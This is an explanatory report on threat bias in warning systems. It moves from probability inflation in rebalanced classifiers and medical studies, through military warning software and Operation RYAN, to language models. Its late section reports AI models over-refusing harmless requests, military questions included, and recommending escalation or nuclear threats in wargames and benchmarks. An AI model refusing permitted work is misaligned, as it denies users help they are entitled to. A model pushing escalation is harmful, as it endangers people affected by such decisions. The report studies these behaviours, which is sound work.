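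Image recognition researchers had already found reasons to separate the two tasks. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), which studies image collections with many rare categories, reports that networks learned more broadly useful features when trained on data in its natural proportions. The researchers then rebalanced only the classifier, the last part of the network, which turns features into a decision. *The Devil is the Classifier* (2020) reports the same pattern for text. The matter is not settled, because *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) gets good results with a loss function that accounts for class frequencies in both stages of training.

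### The size of the inflation in medical data

The best evidence on how much rebalancing inflates probabilities comes from medicine. Like military warning models, hospital models predict rare and serious events, and researchers can compare their predictions with what happened to the patients.

The early work used logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran 24 simulated scenarios 2,000 times each, training models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They measured the error with the calibration intercept, which is roughly how far the log of the predicted odds must shift for the predictions to be right on average. A negative value means the predictions were too high.

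The simulation results match the inflation formula well. If 1% of patients have the condition, balancing the data multiplies the odds by 99, so the formula predicts an intercept of about −4.6. The typical intercept was −4.5 or lower. If 10% of patients have the condition, the formula predicts −2.2, and the typical intercept was −2.1 or lower. Without rebalancing, the intercepts were close to zero.

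The same researchers built models to diagnose ovarian cancer, using data from 3,369 women with tumours, about 20% of whom had a malignant one. Balancing the data did not help the models tell malignant tumours from benign ones. It raised the share of cancers caught at a 50% threshold from about 30% to about 70%, but lowering the threshold on the original model had much the same effect. Because balancing inflated the predicted risks, using the balanced models to treat every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have been worse than treating nobody, after allowing for the harm of unnecessary treatment.

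Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to more flexible methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They combined six learning algorithms with four ways of rebalancing the data and a control to make 30 models, then tested them in 18 scenarios with 2,000 simulated datasets each. In every scenario, models trained without correction were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. The corrected models usually overestimated risk, both in the simulations and when predicting deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients.

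One exception was random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They often stayed well calibrated after oversampling in the simulations, though not with the intensive-care data. When events were very rare, rebalancing also helped random forests and one other method, support vector machines, to separate the two groups.

In the largest comparison, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained published and new models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 real patients. The models predicted outcomes ranging from undiagnosed diabetes to death in intensive care. The researchers balanced the training data in three ways and left everything else unchanged.

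Rebalancing barely affected how well the models ranked patients by risk. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, fell by 0.002 to 0.01. But the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, while models trained on the original data often scored below 0.1.

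In one dataset, the models predicted whether patients would survive sepsis, and 92.6% did. The balanced models underestimated survival by about the amount expected from the formula, so they overestimated death. Balancing inflates the estimated probability of whichever outcome is rarer, which in early warning is an attack.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found much less inflation from weights. Liu tested two methods based on decision trees on five public datasets. Weighting the rare class raised the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies only from 5.2 to 5.8 percentage points. A likely reason is that deep decision trees can keep dividing the training data until each final group contains only one kind of case. The tree then scores that group 0% or 100% whatever the weight. The formula gives the score that minimizes the weighted loss when cases with the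 same evidence can turn out either way, so it may not describe a model that has nearly memorized its examples.

None of these experiments used military data. The formula is mathematical, so it applies to missile tracks as well as X-rays, provided that training comes close to minimizing the weighted loss. The effects on learning were found in particular datasets and models, and nobody can say how large they would be in a warning system without testing one.

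### Undoing the inflation

An engineer who knows the weight can reverse the formula:

q = s / (s + w(1 − s))

With w = 99, the correction turns a score of 84% back into 5% and a score of 50% into 1%. The inflation also preserves the order of cases, because a higher true probability always produces a higher score. On this view, weighted training is harmless because one line of code can always recover the correct probability.

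The objection is right if the engineer knows every adjustment made in training and the model has learned in the way the formula assumes. Caplin and colleagues corrected their pneumonia scores this way and found them well calibrated. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues applied a similar adjustment to their logistic models, and it nearly always corrected the average error. But the correction cannot recover patterns the model never learned, and keeping the scores in the same order is not enough for a warning system. A doctor can use a ranking to decide which of 500 X-rays to read first, but a commander with a single warning needs to know how likely it is to be real.

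Correcting a score also requires knowing w. A score of 84% means a 5% chance of attack if the only adjustment was a weight of 99. If the developer instead balanced the data, and one window in 10,000 contains an attack, the same score means a 0.05% chance. A military that buys a model from a contractor might not know which applies. Rounding can also lose information. On a screen that shows whole percentages, "99%" from a model with 99-to-1 weights could mean any true probability from 40% to 67%, and "100%" could mean anything higher.

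Even reversing the documented weight may give the wrong correction, because the weight's effect can fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected neural networks early in training, but after long training the networks usually behaved as if they had been trained without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why this happens once a network can separate all its training examples. In the 2018 experiments, part of the effect returned with L2 regularization, a penalty on large values of the model's adjustable numbers. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), that penalty restored the effect in one image task but not when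 one class was much rarer than the other.

Caplin and colleagues stopped training once the loss on separate validation images no longer improved, which may be why their networks followed the formula so well. If the effect of the weights has faded, dividing the odds by 99 corrects an error that no longer exists, and a true 50% chance of attack would appear as 1%. An engineer trying to remove a threat bias could therefore hide a real attack.

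Other models become distorted in ways that no single value of w can fix. Carriero and colleagues tried to repair their models by dividing all the odds by a constant. This corrected the average risk, but many models remained badly calibrated because their high predictions were still too high relative to their low ones. Liu found that a correction based only on the changed base rate did not work after SMOTE, probably because the artificial cases it creates do not look like real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes weighted tree models whose scores cluster near 0% and 100%, so adjusting them all by one factor cannot spread them out correctly.

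More flexible methods can often repair such models by comparing their scores with actual outcomes and fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Liu used this approach to reduce the calibration error after SMOTE by about two thirds. But fitting the curve requires cases with known outcomes, including enough real events in roughly their natural proportion. Hospitals collect such cases every week, while nuclear warning systems have no data from real attacks.

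The error can also grow when one program passes its score to another that doesn't account for the training weights. Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect something ten times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window. With a base rate of one in 10,000, each sensor's evidence alone implies a 0.1% chance of attack, and the two together imply 1% if their errors are independent. If the software for each sensor was trained with 99-to-1 weights, each will report 9% instead. A fusion program that treats both numbers as calibrated probabilities will calculate that each sensor's evidence favours an attack by 990 to 1. Its method of combining them is valid, but with these inputs it will report a 99% chance of attack.

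## Whether military warning systems are built to prefer false alarms

Militaries keep the training of their warning software mostly secret, so outsiders have to judge it from published requirements, contractors' statements and history. This evidence shows clearly that militaries fear missing an attack, but it shows much less about whether developers build that fear into a loss function. One prominent American project that applies machine learning to missile warning aims to remove false alarms. But even if the loss function doesn't penalize misses more heavily, a model can learn to prefer false alarms from people who over-report threats because they expect blame for missing one.

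### What buyers ask for

Buyers usually specify how well a detector must perform and leave the method to the contractor. A typical radar requirement gives a probability of detecting a target of a certain size at a certain range, and a tolerable false-alarm rate. Many radars also adjust their threshold automatically to keep that rate steady, raising the threshold where rain or ground echoes make the background noisier. This is Neyman and Pearson's approach in practice. When buyers of cockpit warning systems specified only a high hit rate, they rewarded contractors for setting the threshold low.

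Neither kind of requirement shows how the contractor trains the model. A buyer who counts only hits and false alarms will accept a model with inflated scores as readily as a calibrated one.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the U.S. armed forces, invited bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports, then issue alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. An alert could go to an analyst who decides what to do, to a person who supervises the system, or to an automated workflow in which other programs use it to drive command and control.

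The requirements Peck lists give figures for speed and data volume but not for misses or false alarms. Contractors should show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. If accuracy meant the share of correct answers, this requirement would favour misses over false alarms. The detector in the running example is right in 99.9% of windows, while a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99%. Developers will therefore need a better measure and will have to decide how much weight to give a miss.

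Peck also doesn't mention any requirement that the confidence scores be calibrated. A score of 90% might be a true probability, a probability inflated by weighted training, or just a way of ranking alerts. An analyst can ask the developer which it is, but in an automated workflow the next program uses the number as given, so two inflated sensor scores could combine into a false near-certainty of attack.

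The project covers missile defence in general, where a false alarm can do more immediate damage than it does in early warning. Peck notes a chronic shortage of interceptors such as the Patriot. A battery that fires at a false alarm wastes an interceptor it may need for a real missile, so a developer building for missile defence has good reason to penalize false alarms heavily.

### Software that removes false tracks

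Northrop Grumman's work for the U.S. Space Force is the best public evidence that developers care about false alarms. In 2024 C4ISRNET, a news outlet covering military electronics, reported that the company was developing "False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning" for the SBIRS satellites. The software compares an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles and marks tracks that are probably false. John Stengel, who directs the work, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors pick up more false tracks.

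Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. Cutting these by 80% would leave about 240 and raise the share of tracks that are real from about 0.08% to 0.4%. These errors occur early, when software joins hot spots into tracks, and very few would reach a commander as a possible attack.

An 80% cut does not by itself show that the software is better at telling missiles from glare. In the running example, a developer could remove 80% of false alarms just by raising the threshold, but the system would then catch about 97% of attacks instead of 99%. Judging the improvement also requires knowing how many real missiles the software marks as false.

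C4ISRNET reports that, according to Stengel, the software is meant to ensure that no "real event or real missile" is sorted wrongly. The Space Force is therefore paying to reduce false alarms only as far as it can without adding misses, which is still a strong preference for false alarms over misses. If the developers trained the model with a heavier penalty for misses, its scores would lean towards "missile" even though the software is meant to reject false tracks. Neither C4ISRNET nor Reim describes the loss function.

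Such a weight is less necessary because the software shows operators even the tracks it classifies as false, and an operator makes the decision. If the software misclassifies a real missile, the missile is missed only if the operator misjudges it too.

The project's current status is unclear. Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim reported that it would enter operational use that year. In November 2026, Agahi wrote only that the company was developing it in 2024, and gave no results from operational use.

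### How blame moves the threshold

A model may learn to over-report threats if the people who supplied its training examples over-reported them, even when the developer counts all errors equally and leaves the mix of examples unchanged.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that blame pushes intelligence agencies back and forth between missing threats and raising false alarms. Critics faulted American agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then faulted the agencies for connecting too much of it in Iraq, where the weapons of mass destruction they had reported did not exist. An agency blamed for a miss lowers its threshold for warnings. The resulting false alarms give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss the next threat. Tetlock and Mellers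 call this the "beta-shift cycle", after the symbol for the threshold in signal detection theory.

Agencies caught in this cycle move along the same ROC curve without reaching a better one. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who are equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the other does the reverse. Criticism can make either forecaster adopt the other's threshold but cannot make them more skilful. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls the resulting attitude "don't make the last mistake". It adds that agencies often hold analysts accountable for following procedures more than for being right, so a shift in the threshold could easily go unnoticed.

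Tetlock and Mellers base their argument on psychological research and well-known failures. They did not measure any agency's threshold for warning, and they describe their curves as speculative. Their argument also counts against a simple version of the claim that warning systems overstate threats, because blame sometimes makes analysts more reluctant to warn. Nuclear warning systems have raised false alarms but have never missed a nuclear attack, so if agencies learned only from their latest mistake, their thresholds should by now be high.

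Politics and the memory of earlier surprise attacks, such as the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, may keep the thresholds low anyway. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Taken literally, a policy of accepting no such chance requires unlimited tolerance for false alarms.

Blame can also distort the probabilities that analysts report, so that a preference for false alarms leads them to overstate the threat itself. Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters who use likelihood scales to draw attention to threats they fear policymakers would otherwise overlook. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 10% chance may call it "likely" because they expect readers to ignore anything so low. Vague wording makes this exaggeration easy to do and hard to detect, since readers may take "could"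 to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

### From cautious reports to biased labels

A model trained on analysts' verdicts learns to predict those verdicts. Suppose a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so analysts label a past case "threat" whenever they put the probability of a threat at 1% or higher, and "no threat" otherwise. A developer trains a model on these labels with the ordinary, unweighted loss function. If the analysts are consistent and the model is given the same evidence, it will output the following scores.

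| True probability of attack | Trained on what happened | Trained on what happened, with w = 99 | Trained on cautious labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | near 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 84% | near 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | near 100% |

Cautious labels can inflate the score more than weighted training does. If every analyst would mark a case with a 5% chance of attack as a threat, the case scores close to 100%. Real analysts disagree, so real scores would be less extreme.

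This kind of bias is also harder to find and remove. A developer who checks the model's calibration against more of the same labels will find it excellent, because nearly all the cases scored near 100% are labeled "threat". There is no weight to reverse, and no formula can recover the difference between a case with a 5% chance of being a threat and one with a 50% chance, because both now receive almost the same score.

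The danger depends on what the labels record. A later radar track or an announced test can often show whether a hot spot was a missile, so a model can learn to recognize launches from facts. It is much harder to establish whether a rival intended to attack, and the label may be only an analyst's opinion. Northrop's software deals with the first kind of question. The Synthesis Engine would take in intelligence reports, so it could reproduce their writers' habits even if its developers never used the reports as labels.

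Training can also preserve a threshold that the agency has since abandoned. If most of the examples date from the years after a notorious missed attack, the model will learn the low warning threshold the agency used then. The agency may raise its threshold after its next false alarm, but the model will not change until someone retrains it.

### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union tried in the 1980s to build a warning system out of reports of this kind. At a closed meeting in May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to work together to detect the preparations, in an operation named RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, argues that memories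 of the German invasion in 1941 influenced the operation.

Neither service had agents who could report an American decision to attack, so their officers looked for indirect signs. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German files on the operation. In February 1983 Moscow instructed its London station to estimate blood bank stocks and to watch the heads of churches and banks, along with the people and places involved in nuclear decisions. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot, large military exercises and the handling of important papers at the U.S. National Archives.

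With a list this long, some alarming signs will appear in any month. If each indicator appeared by chance in one peaceful month out of ten, about 29 of the 292 would appear in a typical one. An officer who reported only the alarming signs would send Moscow those 29 and leave out the 263 whose absence suggested peace. In his commentary on the files, Fischer finds no evidence that the KGB or the East Germans ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights. The files do not include a threshold for how many signs would have amounted to a warning.

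Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said the reporting rules made this worse. He said officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. According to an excerpt from a biography of Gordievsky, published as CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky*, Andropov was convinced that his officers would find evidence of a coming attack, so they found it. Fischer cites another former KGB officer, Yuri Shvets, who wrote that information from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

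Asking officers to report even doubtful signs of an attack means preferring false alarms to missed attacks. This is reasonable if the people reading the reports remember the instruction. They will overestimate the threat if they take each report as the officer's own judgement that an attack is likely. Moscow had asked for doubtful signs and then, according to Gordievsky, treated the many reports it received as new information about NATO.

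Not every report was alarming. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, recalled that the programme had been reduced to regular statements that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Some officials also saw the danger of false warnings. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, told the East Germans that the indicators needed to be more precise and that the services had to avoid being deceived by the indicators.

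### The computer model

RYAN is sometimes described as an early case of a computer predicting nuclear war. The fullest account of the computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB developed the model, which the board calls VRYAN, in the 1970s. About 200 employees fed it data, and it reportedly produced a monthly report for the Politburo.

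The model added up tens of thousands of weighted military, economic and political factors to compare Soviet power with American power, which was fixed at 100. It did not track signs of an attack. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it reached 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

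A falling score meant danger only under the KGB's premise that the United States might be tempted to strike if it had decisive superiority. The model could have measured the balance of power perfectly and still led its users to overestimate the chance of attack. It also had no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from. Its factors reportedly came from what Soviet experts believed had been decisive in the Second World War.

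The board wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". It found no evidence that the score was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. But it suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, would have found a numerical and apparently scientific answer persuasive.

### The dispute over the 1983 war scare

Historians disagree about whether any of this brought the world close to war. They focus on Able Archer 83, an exercise in November 1983 in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams wrongly reporting an alert at American bases and implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on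 heightened alert, and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Fischer also judged in 1997 that the Soviet fear was real.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the story of a near miss. He points out that the evidence linking RYAN to the exercise consists of several versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Drawing on archives from across the former Soviet bloc, Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made. The services did not finalize the list of indicators until 1986.

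Miles also finds that the people around RYAN distrusted it. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought it a waste of time. A senior Soviet official, Vadim Zagladin, noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought a Soviet system deserved the same suspicion. Even Andropov told the East Germans in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Historians including Mark Kramer, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny share Miles's doubts, and Miles observes that those who use Eastern archives most are the most sceptical.

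The question is still open. The KGB's own archives have never been generally open, so the missing evidence may exist but be inaccessible. Kaplan (2021) argues in *Apocalypse Averted*, using American documents released after Miles's article, that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Fischer now partly agrees with the sceptics. In his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, he calls himself the most culpable of those mesmerized by Gordievsky's material, though he still believes that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid.

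Both accounts could be largely correct, since some of the disagreement may come from using one name for two things. The board describes a computer model that was already scoring the balance of power, while Miles writes mostly about the network for collecting and analysing indicators, which was unfinished.

If Miles is right, RYAN is weak evidence that biased reports can drive leaders towards war, but better evidence that experienced officials discount a warning system they distrust. His argument casts less doubt on the claim that officers were under pressure to report alarming signs, although that claim also relies heavily on Gordievsky's word.

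The advisory board was also concerned that American analysts had erred in the opposite direction. In 1984 two American intelligence estimates stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence was too mixed for such certainty. It recommended that analysts give each possible explanation of Soviet behaviour two separate weights, one for the probability that it was correct and another for the harm that would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. It did not ask them to compensate for the overconfidence by calling the danger more likely.

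## Whether language models lean towards seeing threats

RYAN's officers had to turn scattered signs into text for leaders. American national security agencies have begun to use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes software under development to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action. Elbaum and Panter expect later versions to summarize documents and predict a rival's moves.

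An engineer can find and change a missile detector's threshold, but a language model has no single threshold to adjust. It might describe a troop movement as "routine", "concerning" or "probable preparation for an attack", depending on its training, its instructions and chance. If training penalized one kind of error more heavily than another, the effect could appear anywhere in the model's answers.

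### Refusals after safety training

The best-documented effect of such lopsided training is that models refuse harmless requests. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. If a refusal is treated as an alarm, answering a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal, is a false alarm. Developers have reason to penalize misses more, since a harmful answer can help a criminal while a needless refusal mostly annoys a user.

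*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. One of its tests, OR-Bench, includes harmless requests that look dangerous. For example, a version of Meta's Llama declined to help with a website for debating free speech. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
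|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Compared with each other, Llama and DeepSeek each make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, as two thresholds on the same ROC curve would. Qwen makes few errors of either kind and Airavata makes many of both, so Qwen is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the developer punished harmful answers heavily, because the model may be bad at telling the two kinds of request apart.

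Comparing a model before and after safety training is more informative. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that one training method, R2D, made models refuse most harmful requests but often many more harmless ones too. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Such comparisons still don't show how heavily the developer weighted each kind of error. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that companies keep their training methods secret, which makes refusals in released models hard to explain.

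OR-Bench exaggerates how often users run into needless refusals. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three recent models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real chat prompts, some of which may have been harmful. Military users may run into needless refusals more often. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested models on 221 questions written by U.S. Army veterans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of them and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The veterans had picked realistic questions that a model was likely to refuse, and the researchers work for a company that sells military models, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to typical use.

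Developers can also keep some of the caution outside the model. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1 with separate classifiers and chose "a wider safety margin" for them, knowing they would block some harmless uses. Even so, the safeguards raise fewer false alarms than those of the earlier Fable 5 did at its launch. Choosing such a margin resembles setting a threshold after training, whereas caution a model has learned is harder to find and adjust.

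Over-refusal shows that training can make a model act cautiously, but not that the model overestimates malice. A model might refuse a question about explosives even if it would put the chance that the user is a terrorist at one in a million. Safety training also penalizes harmful answers rather than missed attacks, and advice to bomb a city could count as a harmful answer. If this training affects advice in a crisis, it may push the model towards restraint.

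### Three meanings of threat bias

A language model that advises a military could lean towards threats in three ways, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning | Example | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating hostile intent | The model describes a routine exercise as preparation for war | Cases where the rival's real intent is known |
| Predicting more escalation than occurs | The model forecasts an air strike, and the rival sends a protest | The rival's actual next move |
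| Recommending force | The model advises a strike where a protest would do | A standard for the best response |

A language model that overestimates hostile intent or predicts too much escalation has a threat bias in the sense used so far, but recommending force is a choice, like an alarm preference.

A model can also recommend force for reasons unrelated to threat. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 100, whether it would order a military intervention. He used 640 versions of five scenarios and ran each version 100 times. A high chance of quick victory raised the score by about 23 points, and strong public support at home raised it by about 26. The seven factors he varied did not include the rival's intentions. A scenario in which a rival might be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction averaged 33, while one about defending a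 partner from invasion averaged 43. A high score in this experiment could therefore reflect a war that seemed winnable and popular rather than a rival that seemed dangerous.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models predict too much escalation. It reports the results of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers, playing against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

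The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A return to pre-crisis positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100 and a limited nuclear strike is 450. With these numbers, he could measure how far each forecast was from the rival's move.

| Model | Average size of error | Average of actual minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts too low by 200 or more |
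|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne subtracts the forecast from the actual move, so a positive average means that rivals escalated more than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 underestimated how much its rivals would escalate, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude showed almost no bias in either direction. GPT-5.2's clear underestimate suggests that language models do not all share a bias towards predicting escalation.

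Gemini overestimated its rivals on average but still missed the attacks that mattered most. In two games with deadlines, it forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of using nuclear weapons, just before GPT-5.2's final move ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecasts also had the largest average error of the three models.

The averages also depend heavily on a few extreme moves, because the numbers are so far apart at the nuclear end of the scale. Gemini made about 180 forecasts. If it had predicted all-out nuclear war 18 times when the rival made only a limited nuclear strike, and its other errors had cancelled out, its average would have been −55.

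Some of GPT-5.2's apparent optimism may also come from facing more aggressive opponents. In games without a deadline, its own moves averaged 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. A forecaster that expected every rival to behave the same way would underestimate Claude and Gemini, and GPT-5.2 faced one of them in all but one of its games.

These games are weak evidence of whether the models overestimate hostile intent, because the briefings already describe the rival as hostile. One side learns that the rival leader is erratic and has a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, the briefing includes credible evidence that the rival may launch within hours and adds that whoever strikes first will probably survive. A model that predicts an attack in this scenario may only be relying on the briefing. The models did treat the briefing differently.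 In one game, Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. Two games are too few to establish a general difference. A useful test would vary the quality of the intelligence and check whether the model's assessment changes with it.

The models' own moves were aggressive. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Claude reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures include some threats against cities as well as strikes, because Payne's scale places such threats above limited nuclear use.

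But the rules rewarded this behaviour. The side that made the more escalatory move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in only 17% of games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. The difference in its behaviour between games with and without a deadline was larger than the difference between models, although the deadline games also used different scenarios.

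Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers that human raters prefer. If raters disliked aggressive answers, the model may have learned to avoid escalation even when it was losing. Such a lopsided penalty would have the opposite effect from the one that critics of military warning AI worry about. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

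### Recommendations to use force

Much of the concern about aggressive language models began with Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Elbaum and Panter describe its wargame, in which a single model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, though most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

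GPT-4-Base, the only model without RLHF, escalated most. This fits the idea that safety training encourages restraint, but it is weak evidence because RLHF also trains a model to follow instructions. A model without that training may choose a nuclear strike because it is failing to follow the task.

Later researchers replaced the long games with single questions that they could repeat many times. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then inserted different countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. In one scenario, a state wants to reopen a settled border treaty and can either accept the border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.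 Most models also recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

In August 2026, much the same team published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

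Models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31% on average) and least often when advising the United States (about 10%). In the 2025 benchmark, the United States had been among the countries most likely to be advised to use force. The two results are compatible, because a state with strong conventional forces has less need for nuclear threats. They also show that advice is a poor measure of perceived threat, because it may reflect what a country can do or what its doctrine permits.

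The 2026 benchmark also tested whether describing a greater threat changes the advice. The researchers added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Since the two statements appeared together, the increase could come from the threat or from the mention of a strike.

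Models rank differently on different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least escalatory models in the 2025 benchmark, yet in Chupilkin's experiment it gave the highest average score for intervention, 39.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave the lowest, 2.1. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English.

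Neither benchmark has correct answers, as their creators emphasize, so the results can show that one model recommends force more often than another, but not that either recommends it too often. Comparing models with people helps a little. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts are a sensible standard, but nobody knows whether their choices would have worked.

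### How much of the escalation is chance

Some of the apparent aggression is inconsistency. In the 2026 benchmark, each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear recommendations, but 78% of them came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Such a model could advise one officer to make a nuclear threat and give another officer milder advice on the same question.

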